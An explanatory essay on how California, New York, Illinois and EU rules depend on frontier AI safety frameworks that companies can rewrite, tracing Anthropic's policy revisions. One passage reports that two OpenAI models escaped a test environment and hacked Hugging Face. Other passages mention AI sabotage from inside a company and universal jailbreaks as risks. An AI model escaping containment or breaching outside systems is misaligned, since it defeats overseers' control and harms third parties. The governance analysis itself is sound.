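# When AI companies can rewrite the safety frameworks that laws rely on

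## What is the problem when a law relies on a safety framework the company can rewrite?

A frontier AI framework is a document a developer publishes to explain how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk from its most capable AI models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023. By December 2025, twelve companies had published or updated one, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. These frameworks began as voluntary policies that a company could adopt, change or drop as it liked.

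California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws that build on AI developers' safety frameworks, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. The laws let each developer write and amend its own framework, so a company can change what the law requires of it by editing its own document.

### What a framework contains

In most frameworks, the company promises to apply certain safeguards if a model becomes able to do a certain dangerous thing. That level of ability is called a capability threshold. The safeguards are the security, deployment and oversight measures that the company attaches to the threshold. The company runs tests, called evaluations, to find out whether a model has reached a threshold or is getting close.

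METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, most often for biological weapons assistance, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Nine set conditions for holding back a model's release and eight for halting its development. All twelve covered how the company would update the text.

For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, pairs one capability threshold with safeguards called "ASL-3 protections". A model meets the threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds (such as an undergraduate science degree) to make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. The safeguards include classifiers (programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers), access controls for trusted users whom the company exempts from that screening,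 payments to outsiders who find ways around it, and security measures against theft of the model.

Both halves leave room for judgment. Someone has to decide how much help is "significant", and Anthropic reserves the right to change the specifics of the safeguards so long as they stay at least as robust. Under this policy, people who work for the company make these decisions. A Responsible Scaling Officer decides how to interpret the text. That officer and the chief executive decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and whether development or release goes ahead. They also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body within Anthropic's governance. The company promises to publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect, so the public may first see a change on the day it starts to apply.

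The *Responsible Scaling Policy* is still voluntary. Anthropic designates a different document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, for California's statute. The voluntary policy better illustrates how frameworks work and change because it has a longer public record, but changing it does not by itself alter a legal duty.

### Three ways a law can lean on the document

Most commonly, the law requires a company to publish a safety framework and follow it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does this for "large frontier developers". Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes these as companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The framework must describe the thresholds used to identify catastrophic capabilities,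 but the company chooses those thresholds. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

A law can also contain a government trigger, a threshold that activates a state duty or power when a model crosses it. A growing number of proposals would need one. In November 2026 a report for California's governor recommended that the state be able to order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The same month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined federal legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Legislators can define the point at which a cap or speed limit takes effect themselves, or they can borrow a definition from the frameworks, where companies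 have already spent years trying to write one. According to the governor's summary, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the California report says the state, not the companies, should set baseline standards. That would reduce the reliance on company documents, but it leaves open who defines the point at which each power begins.

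Finally, a law can treat compliance with the framework as compliance with the law. A company accused of carelessness could then answer that it had followed its own document. European law does this in part. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that a Code of Practice spells out the relevant provisions of the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign the Code are asked to define their own tiers of risk.

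### The problem in one invented case

Suppose a company publishes a safety framework in January. The company promises to take two steps before releasing any model that can significantly help a science graduate make a known pathogen (threshold T). It will put screening classifiers on every product and have outside experts try to break them (safeguard S). A statute makes the promise binding.

In June the company's tests show that its next model is close to T. Finishing S will take four more months, and a rival is about to launch. The company could wait, break the law by releasing the model without S, or amend the framework. It might raise T to cover only models that can guide the graduate through every step without other help. Or it might keep T and weaken S, so that the classifiers cover only the free product. The company publishes the amended framework in July and releases the model in August.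 A state lawyer who compares the release with the framework then in force finds no violation.

The promise was binding from January to June, when no model was near T and keeping it barely constrained the company. The penalty is meant to make the company keep its promise, but it also gives the company a reason to rewrite the promise before releasing a model, because releasing without S risks a fine under the old text but not under the new one.

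When a company weakens its safety framework, the effect depends on how the law uses the framework. If the law requires the company to publish a framework and follow it, the company now has to do less. If a threshold in the framework also triggers a government power, raising the threshold delays that power without any official's agreement. If following the framework counts as complying with the law, the company can cite the weaker version in its defence.

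The effect of a rewrite also depends on how the law refers to the framework. A fixed reference points to one dated version of an outside document, so the law would keep using the January text even after the company's July edit. A moving reference points to the document as amended from time to time, so the July edit would automatically become part of the law.

Requiring companies to publish changes to their frameworks gives some protection. Anthropic, explaining why it endorsed SB 53, wrote that the law ensures companies can't abandon their commitments "quietly" later, as models improve or competition grows. A company can still abandon them openly, though doing so may embarrass it. It is hard to judge how much that embarrassment would deter a company. Williams and Freund thought that Anthropic's earlier pledge to pause if it could not make its models safe enough had made a reckless release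 more damaging to its reputation, and that dropping the pledge in February 2026 made such a release more likely. They also admitted that they had never much expected the company to pause.

Models are now close enough to some thresholds that the June stage of the story is a practical concern. On November 10, 2026, as Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold in its voluntary policy for AI-driven acceleration of AI research. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. Five days earlier, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.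 The invented case instead concerns what a company may do in the weeks before it declares a threshold met.

### Why not write the thresholds into the statute?

Legislators could avoid this problem by setting T and S themselves, but they mostly haven't, for decent reasons. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, notes that companies hold much of the relevant technical expertise. It also describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI changes so fast that a government that acts early may entrench rules that don't work, while one that waits leaves people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by making companies disclose their practices and the evidence behind them, which can inform later, firmer rules.

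There is also little settled science for a legislature to write into law. Anthropic concedes in its policy that it cannot yet give highly specific details in advance about which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough. A legislature that put a number in the statute would be guessing at something the developers themselves can't supply.

Companies have real reasons to revise their frameworks. One is that they make mistakes. After a year with its first policy, Anthropic (2026) recorded in its public log of updates that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the safety margin the policy required, a factor of six between current models and the threshold. The company concluded that nobody could yet measure such a margin with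 confidence. Other revisions follow new evidence. In October 2024 Anthropic decided that an early level of autonomous ability did not warrant the stronger safeguards its policy had required at that level, and made it a trigger for further testing instead. Companies also identify new risks, and the same revision added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

Williams and Freund expect today's frameworks to go out of date and think companies should keep changing them. They also relay Anthropic's argument against rigid promises, which is that a company has a reason not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold if doing so triggers very burdensome safeguards or a pause. If a law stopped companies from changing their frameworks, this pressure might instead influence how they evaluate their models, which outsiders would find harder to detect.

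A company learns most about whether T was well drawn when it has a model near T to test, which is also when T starts to cost it money. Honest corrections and convenient ones will therefore tend to arrive around the same time, with similar explanations. A law that treats all late amendments as suspect, or all early ones as safe, will misjudge some of them.

### Loosening, tightening and clarifying

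Amendments to a safety framework can be sorted by comparing what the company must do about any model it might build under the old text and under the new one. A loosening change removes a duty, weakens it or delays it. A tightening change adds a duty, strengthens it or makes it start sooner. A clarifying change settles what the old text meant and keeps the duties that a reasonable reader already thought it imposed.

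Anthropic's log has clear examples of the first two. In May 2025 the company narrowed the list of attackers its ASL-3 security had to withstand. It had previously excluded only the most sophisticated insiders working under state pressure, but now excluded sophisticated insiders in general. The company argued that the risks in question did not call for such protection, but even if that is right, the change loosened the framework. In April 2026 Anthropic tightened the framework by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside review of the company's risk reports.

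Many edits are hard to classify as either clarifying a framework or loosening it. After missing a three-month deadline, Anthropic clarified how to count the interval and, in the same revision, lengthened it to six months. The company said it extended the interval because rushing made the tests worse.

A harder case is the threshold for automated AI research. In February 2026 the policy described it as AI compressing two years of past progress into one. Readers noticed that this could mean doubling either the pace at which AI capabilities improve or only researchers' productivity. In April Anthropic chose the pace of improvement. That threshold is harder to reach because, as the policy explains, doubling what goes into research does not necessarily double what comes out. For anyone who had read the old wording as productivity, the clarification loosened the policy, because safeguards would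 start later than they had expected. Anthropic said on its website that the edit did not significantly change the policy's substance. In the policy's changelog, it also described the changes as mostly clarifying, but said this one involved "some substantive changes" to reflect its underlying intent.

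## What do current laws say about changing a framework?

Anthropic's April edit changed no legal duty because the policy was voluntary. If the company made the same edit to its compliance framework, the document it designates for California's SB 53, it would have to decide whether the change was a "material modification". It would have 30 days to publish the new text and a reason for a material modification, but SB 53 would require no explanation for other changes.

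New York and Illinois have adopted the same rule. In all three states, the company can change its framework first and explain later, and no official can refuse the change. The European Union requires more, but it also lets the company act first.

### California's rule

SB 53's rules on frameworks are in one section of state law, which Public.Law reproduces as *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that covers ten topics, including the company's thresholds, safeguards, use of outside assessors, cybersecurity and the risks from models it uses only internally. Another topic is how the company revisits and updates the framework, including any criteria that trigger an update.

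A company must comply with its framework, including any promise it makes there about amendments. If the framework requires the board to approve every change, a chief executive who changes it alone puts the company in breach. But SB 53 doesn't require a company to make such a promise, and a company that has made one can remove it by following the promised procedure.

The company must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material modification, it must publish the modified framework and "a justification for that modification within 30 days".

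The 30 days start when a company modifies its framework, so the public may not see the new text for a month. The invented company that raises threshold T so that it can release a model without safeguard S could adopt the new text on July 1, release the model on July 10, and publish the text and its reason for the change on July 31. It is unclear whether the release would be lawful, because SB 53 has no rule about when a modified framework replaces the old one. The Attorney General could argue that the company must comply with its published framework until it publishes the new one. The company could answer that legislators allowed 30 days because they expected companies to make changes before publishing them.

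The invented company would have another problem on July 10. A large developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model. The report must summarise its risk assessments and the other steps it took to meet its framework's requirements. The company would have to describe how it followed a text that outsiders could not read. If it let readers think it meant the old text, it would risk breaking the statute's ban on misleading statements.

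That ban covers materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk a developer's models pose and how the developer manages that risk. For large developers, it also covers such statements about whether they are following their frameworks. It exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances.

The ban probably also applies to the justification for an amendment, since that is a statement about how the company manages risk. If a company loosens a threshold to keep up with a rival's launch but attributes the change to new scientific evidence, it could face a penalty for the false explanation, even though it would have complied if it had given the commercial reason.

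Under California's SB 53, a large developer faces penalties if it fails to publish a required document, makes a misleading statement, fails to report a safety incident or doesn't follow its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue, and the penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, according to the full act in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A $1 million penalty is about 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest of these developers, which have revenue just above $500 million, and a far smaller share for the leading developers.

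### What California does not require

SB 53 defines twelve terms, including "property" and "model weight", but it doesn't define "material modification" (DLA Piper, 2025). A court deciding what the term means might borrow from US securities law, where a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. A modification would then be material if it would matter to a reasonable outsider judging how the company handles catastrophic risk. Or the court might ask whether the modification changes what the company has to do about any model it might build.

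Raising T would be material on either reading. The two readings could differ on smaller edits, such as lengthening the interval between tests from three months to six. That changes a duty, but a company might argue that no reasonable outsider would care. The act requires courts to construe it "liberally" to serve its purposes, which favours the broader reading. But the company is the first to decide whether an edit is material, and an outsider who wants to check has to compare the versions line by line.

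No California agency can settle the meaning in advance. The act lets the Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, make regulations only to recognise equivalent federal rules on incident reporting. Starting by January 1, 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend updates each year, but only to the definitions that determine which models and developers the act covers. Earlier drafts of the act, SB 53, provided for independent audits from 2030 and let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers it covered. Legislators removed both provisions in response to opposition, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

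SB 53 also doesn't require a company to give notice before changing its framework, or to send the state the new text afterwards. Large developers must regularly send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use, but they only have to publish the framework on their websites. The Attorney General therefore learns of an amendment the same way the public does.

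There is also no test for the reason a company gives. The company doesn't have to list the duties it has weakened, supply evidence or show that the new text protects the public as well as the old one did, so one honest sentence might be enough. It can redact what it publishes where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If it does, it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

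Finally, no official can reject, delay or suspend a change. The Attorney General can act only on a violation, and amending a framework doesn't violate SB 53 if the company publishes the amendment on time with a truthful reason. The act's whistleblower protections cover employees who work on critical safety risks if they have reasonable cause to believe that their employer has violated the act, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety. An employee who thinks a lawful amendment is reckless has to rely on the second ground, which is harder to meet.

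Even a real violation could go unnoticed. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify that companies comply. Enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions.

Current laws still place some limits on what a company can do by rewriting its framework. The framework must address all ten topics, so a company can raise a threshold but can't leave thresholds out. SB 53 also leaves duties under other laws in place. If a model hurts people after its developer loosens its framework, those people can still sue for negligence, and their lawyers could use the old text to show which precautions the company once thought reasonable. But people normally can't bring such a suit until someone has been hurt.

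### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending bill, published by the New York State Senate, repeats California's rule almost word for word. Companies must review their frameworks every year and publish any material modification within 30 days, with a justification. The bill doesn't define "material", require advance notice or give anyone the power to refuse a change. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

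New York requires more detail than California. In California a framework must describe how the company "approaches" each topic, while in New York it must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" it. This difference could matter for amendments because a company rarely needs to amend a vague framework. If it has promised only "appropriate" safeguards, it can weaken them without changing the text. Under New York's wording, the Attorney General could argue that such a vague framework never met the law's requirements.

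New York is also creating an office to administer the law, inside the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. Large developers will pay its costs. The office can make rules to implement the act "as needed". It can also consider further reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. The act gives "the transmission of frontier AI frameworks to the office" as an example.

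These powers probably cover some rules on amendments. Defining "material modification" would help implement a duty already in the act. Requiring companies to send the office every amended framework, perhaps with the changes marked, would fit the example in the act.

A rule requiring companies to submit a change 30 days before it takes effect would be easier to challenge. The office could call it another reporting requirement, but a company could reply that legislators had already chosen a timetable that starts when a change is made. A rule requiring the office's consent to a change would go well beyond reporting and publication, and nothing in the act clearly supports it.

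The office may also be able to make companies report framework changes through their disclosure statements. A large developer can't develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement on file with the office. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information in it materially changes. The act requires the statement to include the company's name, addresses, major owners and contacts, plus anything else the office requires. If the office asked for thresholds and safeguards, a company that materially changed them would have to file again. Companies would surely object that the items listed in the act only identify the developer and that legislators never meant a registration form to hold a safety policy. Even if the office won that argument, it would receive an updated filing but couldn't block the change.

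Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the third state law of this kind and the first to require independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contains the same 30-day rule in its engrossed version, an official print from before the final act. Each year an outside auditor checks whether the company has complied with the whole section on frameworks, including that rule. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must report and explain any material departures from the requirements. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

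An independent auditor will therefore have to check whether the company published its material changes on time, and decide which changes were material. The auditor doesn't have to judge whether a change was wise. According to *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, the audits confirm that companies comply with "their own standards". If the invented company loosens its framework in July and releases its model in August, an auditor in December will compare the release with the loosened text.

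### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", its term for large-scale harms that such models could cause. The safety and security chapter of a Code of Practice, completed in July 2025, sets out one way to do this. The Code is formally voluntary, but the European Commission has indicated that it will focus its enforcement on whether signatories adhere to it, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. Companies that don't sign have to show that they comply with the Act in some other way.

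Under the Code, a signatory must assess its framework every twelve months after putting a model on the market, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the framework or will do so. Such grounds could include a serious incident or a major change in how the company develops its models. The company must consider whether its measures suit the risks, now and over the next twelve months, and whether it has followed them. It must record any lapses and the reasons for them.

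The company then updates the framework as appropriate, keeping it at least "state of the art". Every update needs a version number, a date and a changelog that describes what changed and why. Within five business days of confirming the update, the company must give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

Every update needs a changelog, so a company can't avoid explaining an edit by calling it immaterial. The AI Office can also object that a loosened framework is no longer state of the art, while the American states have no comparable standard. However, the public may learn less than it does in California, because signatories only have to publish a summary of the framework and its updates, and only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks.

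The AI Office still sees the new text after the company has adopted it, and the Code gives it no veto. But since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a company to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company could follow the Code's amendment procedure and still face these measures if its new framework left a systemic risk unmitigated, because the duty to mitigate comes from the AI Act, which the company can't change.

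| Law | Who the company must tell | When | What reasons it must give | Who can object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force) | The public, on its website | Within 30 days of a material modification | A justification, with no set standard | Nobody can block the change. The Attorney General can sue over a missing publication or a misleading reason |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The public, on its website, and the new state office if it makes a rule to that effect | Within 30 days of a material modification | A justification, with no set standard | Nobody can block the change. The Attorney General can sue on the same grounds as in California |
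| Illinois (framework duties from January 2028) | The public, on its website | Within 30 days of a material modification | A justification, with no set standard | Nobody can block the change. A yearly outside auditor reports on compliance |
| EU Code of Practice (signatories) | The AI Office, and the public in summary where necessary | Within five business days of confirming any update | A changelog describing how and why the framework changed | Nobody can block the change in advance. The Commission can later require fixes, restrict the model or fine the company |

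### Two earlier American bills had a floor

California and New York both came close to enacting a statutory floor, a minimum duty that no change to a framework can remove.

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, also required developers to write a safety protocol and follow it. But it imposed other duties that didn't depend on the protocol. A developer couldn't release a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. Before training a covered model, the developer had to be able to shut it down completely.

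Under SB 1047, the invented company would have gained much less from its July amendment. It could still have raised T and released the model without S. But the Attorney General could then have argued that the release posed an unreasonable risk even though the new text allowed it, and cited the January text as evidence that the company once thought so too.

With this kind of floor, nobody knows in advance exactly which risks a court will find unreasonable, and a cautious company might hold back a model that was safe enough. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI and other large technology companies fought the bill, arguing that it would chill the AI economy. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because, he said, it singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering whether anyone would use them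 in risky settings.

New York's legislature passed a similar rule in June 2025. An early Senate print of the bill required large developers to write a safety protocol, among other steps, before deploying a frontier model. The version that passed also required appropriate safeguards against unreasonable risks of critical harm and barred companies from deploying a model that would create such a risk. A company that materially modified its protocol had to publish the new version, but the modification did not change the ban on deploying unreasonably risky models.

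Hochul signed the bill that December on the understanding that legislators would amend it. The amendment replaced much of the text with text from California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It also removed the bar on deployment. Companies no longer had to publish their safety plans before releasing a model, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, from the original $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

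Both states' laws keep a trace of the old minimum standard in a legislative finding that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. This might help a court interpret the rest of the act, but it is only a finding, so a company can't be penalized for ignoring it.

### Proposals to change these rules

California's rule on changing a framework appears unchanged since it was enacted in 2025. Counsel Stack, a legal research service, lists only the 2025 act as the source of the section, and bills from the 2026 session would normally take effect in January 2027.

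OpenAI did ask for changes to SB 53 during that session. In July two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the incident fell outside the law's disclosure rules. On August 21 the company proposed requiring developers to monitor models for signs of similar behaviour during training and evaluation. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development to stop models "from circumventing internal security controls", according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The session had only days left, and The Next Web reported that it was unclear whether the changes could pass in time.

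OpenAI's request would have reduced what companies could change by putting a duty to monitor models in training into the statute, where they couldn't edit it. As reported, the request didn't cover how companies amend their frameworks. OpenAI may also have had a commercial motive. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), an executive at another AI company said the extra costs could protect established developers from smaller competitors, though he allowed that the protections might also be necessary.

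OpenAI later backed four other California bills. One would create a system for independent safety assessments and another would set standards for AI auditors, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. Outside assessors could make it easier to tell whether a company was following its safety framework, but they wouldn't by themselves stop the company from rewriting it.

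Other states may pass similar laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus, including in bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, around requiring companies to publish and implement safety frameworks. It says legislators are also drawing on the same elements for a possible federal bill.

Anthropic has published two outlines of what federal law might contain. In June 2026 it proposed that developers publish a safety framework, as California and New York already require, and also publish regular risk reports and engage independent evaluators. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* summarises the plan. The rules would address four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control over AI systems, and AI that speeds up AI development. The government would also have legal authority to block or delay deployments that pose catastrophic risks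 (Quartz, 2026). Officials could then stop a dangerous release even if the company had rewritten its framework to permit it. They would still need a standard for what counts as dangerous, and if they took that standard from the company's framework, the company could change it.

The second outline, the November essay by Anthropic chief executive Amodei, lists five principles for legislation: requirements for risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier of AI. None is specifically about how a company may change its own framework, but several could limit the effect of a change. For example, an embedded evaluator might hear about a planned amendment before the public did, and a speed limit in federal law would apply whatever threshold a company chose.

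Congress could also replace the state rules. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order targeting state AI regulation, days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, as the National Law Review notes. An executive order can't override a state statute by itself, and federal legislation has largely stalled. That may change in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Democratic leaders want to pass an AI bill, though the White House may resist it.

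How much of the state laws would survive depends on how broadly Congress writes the bill. Anthropic wants "surgical" preemption that leaves states free to regulate matters such as child safety, outside the specific safety functions a federal law covers. Those functions would probably include safety frameworks. SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law preempts it, so a federal act that regulated frameworks but had no rule on amending them could end even California's requirement that developers publish a change and justify it within 30 days.

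## How have companies changed their frameworks since 2023?

Before 2026, no American law required a company to explain a change to its safety framework. The revisions companies made before then are the best evidence of how they treat their frameworks when little besides their reputation holds them to what they wrote. Anthropic has the longest record, with nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have each rewritten or replaced a framework at least once.

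### Anthropic relaxes its methods, October 2024

The first version of Anthropic's policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, each with its own safeguards. Anthropic promised to pause if a model was about to reach the next level and the safeguards weren't ready. The policy also named tests in advance and called for new ones every three months, or sooner if a model's "effective compute" had grown fourfold. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the methods.

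Version 2.0 of Anthropic's framework took effect on October 15, 2024. It retained the commitment to pause but relaxed most of the commitments about method. The three-month interval became six months. Anthropic now had to make an affirmative case that a model was "sufficiently far" from each threshold, rather than show that it passed named tests. The company dropped a rule about using 1% of compute to draw out a model's best performance, along with the sixfold safety margin it had been unable to measure. It also replaced its detailed list of ASL-3 safeguards with general standards that the safeguards had to meet.

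Anthropic explained in the policy's changelog that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance. That was a real problem, but the solution gave the people applying the policy much more discretion. It is much harder for an outsider to judge whether an argument that a model is far from a threshold was good enough than to check whether a company ran a named test by a certain date.

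A few of the changes removed protections. The lower ASL-2 security standard no longer covered distillation attacks, in which someone trains a copy of a model on its answers, because Anthropic said models at that level hadn't yet reached dangerous thresholds. Other changes tightened the policy. Anthropic would now write reports on each model's capabilities and safeguards, seek outside experts' views on them, and have its own staff criticise them. A week later, it released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

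### Two small revisions before Claude Opus 4

The next two revisions were much shorter. On March 31, 2025, version 2.1 added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also split the threshold for automated AI research in two. On its website, Anthropic described these changes as "minor updates clarifying" when a model would need more than ASL-3 safeguards.

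Version 2.1 also removed Anthropic's commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. Anthropic now promised only to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards, arguing that dangerous abilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic was less than two months from releasing its first model with ASL-3 safeguards, and the old commitment would have required it to define tests for ASL-4 by then.

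Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025. Eight days earlier, in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it had edited a footnote to exclude sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop.

Anthropic gave a separate argument about each danger the standard addressed. For chemical and biological weapons, it was worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets around a model's safeguards, than through theft. It also thought few employees could steal a model. For automated AI research, it was mainly worried about AI systems sabotaging the company from inside, which doesn't require theft.

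The first argument is questionable because a stolen model comes without classifiers and one thief can pass it to many people. The argument depends mostly on how many employees could steal the model, which outsiders can't check.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, later wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that people inside Anthropic had been confused about what ASL-3 security was for. On one reading it was achievable but not very ambitious, and on another it was ambitious but not reasonably achievable. This account makes it more plausible that Anthropic was bringing the text closer to what it could deliver, but it doesn't show whether the security in place on May 22 would have failed the old standard.

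### Version 3.0 drops the promise to pause

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy still opened by describing it as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed that language.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do, such as keeping its existing ASL-3 protections, from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry-wide measures include much harder safeguards for more capable models, such as security strong enough to stop a state from stealing them. Anthropic will advocate for these measures but doesn't promise to adopt them alone.

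According to Williams and Freund, the old policy started with strong safeguards and let Anthropic lower them if competitors weren't adopting similar ones, while the new one starts with weaker safeguards and has Anthropic raise them if competitors do the same or it has a clear lead. They also found that Anthropic no longer promises that, once a model can do the work of an entry-level AI researcher, the company will make an "affirmative case" that it has reduced risks to acceptable levels. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, so the loosening affected only future models.

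In exchange, Anthropic took on new disclosure duties. It must publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals for its safety work. The goals aren't binding, but Anthropic says it will grade its own progress against them. It must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its released models and any internal ones that add significant risk. Outside experts must review these reports in some circumstances. At first, this applied only if a model was extremely capable and Anthropic had significantly redacted the report.

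### Why Anthropic said it made the change

The first of three reasons Anthropic gave in its announcement was that its thresholds had turned out to be much vaguer than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high either. It had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such studies finish.

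Second, governments had moved slowly, and the political mood had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Third, one company might not be able to build the safeguards for later levels alone. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which had concluded that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined the later levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

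Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the matching safeguards ready by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down so much that it amounted to a pause. He didn't think Anthropic should do that while other companies kept going. He expected that a company that paused alone and tried to raise the alarm would look deluded and help its rivals hire and attract funding.

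He also thought the old promise was distorting the company's work, because admitting that a model had crossed a threshold had such serious consequences. He preferred goals that were ambitious but achievable. His best example was the effort to make Claude resist jailbreaks about chemical and biological weapons. Many teams with other priorities had to cooperate, and he believed they wouldn't have got as far without something like the policy. He was less sure that the result was worth the effort.

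### The objections

Readers of Karnofsky's post complained most forcefully about trust. One said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He argued that a company hasn't made a commitment if it can change it at any time. In his view, Anthropic was only ever going to pause if its leaders thought pausing was a good idea, because otherwise they would change the policy. Another reader said that people had chosen careers based on the promise.

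Karnofsky replied that he had always expected a completely new kind of policy to change dramatically, and that he had seen few specifics about who promised what to whom. The old policy did contain an exception for cases where competitors were less careful. But he conceded that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was binding itself "to the mast", and that Anthropic bore responsibility for that.

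Some people had expected this. While OpenAI's framework was still in its first version, one reader commented on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* that Anthropic's presentation of the policy was misleading in practice. He argued that the text didn't strictly require a pause, and said he didn't expect one.

Another objection concerned the claim that the world is worse off if careful companies fall behind careless ones. A reader pointed out that companies aren't careful or careless by nature. If a careful company drops its restrictions to keep up with a careless one, it is no longer clear why its lead is worth protecting. Anthropic can answer that its other safeguards and its safety research still set it apart, but that answer gets weaker with each safeguard it gives up to keep up.

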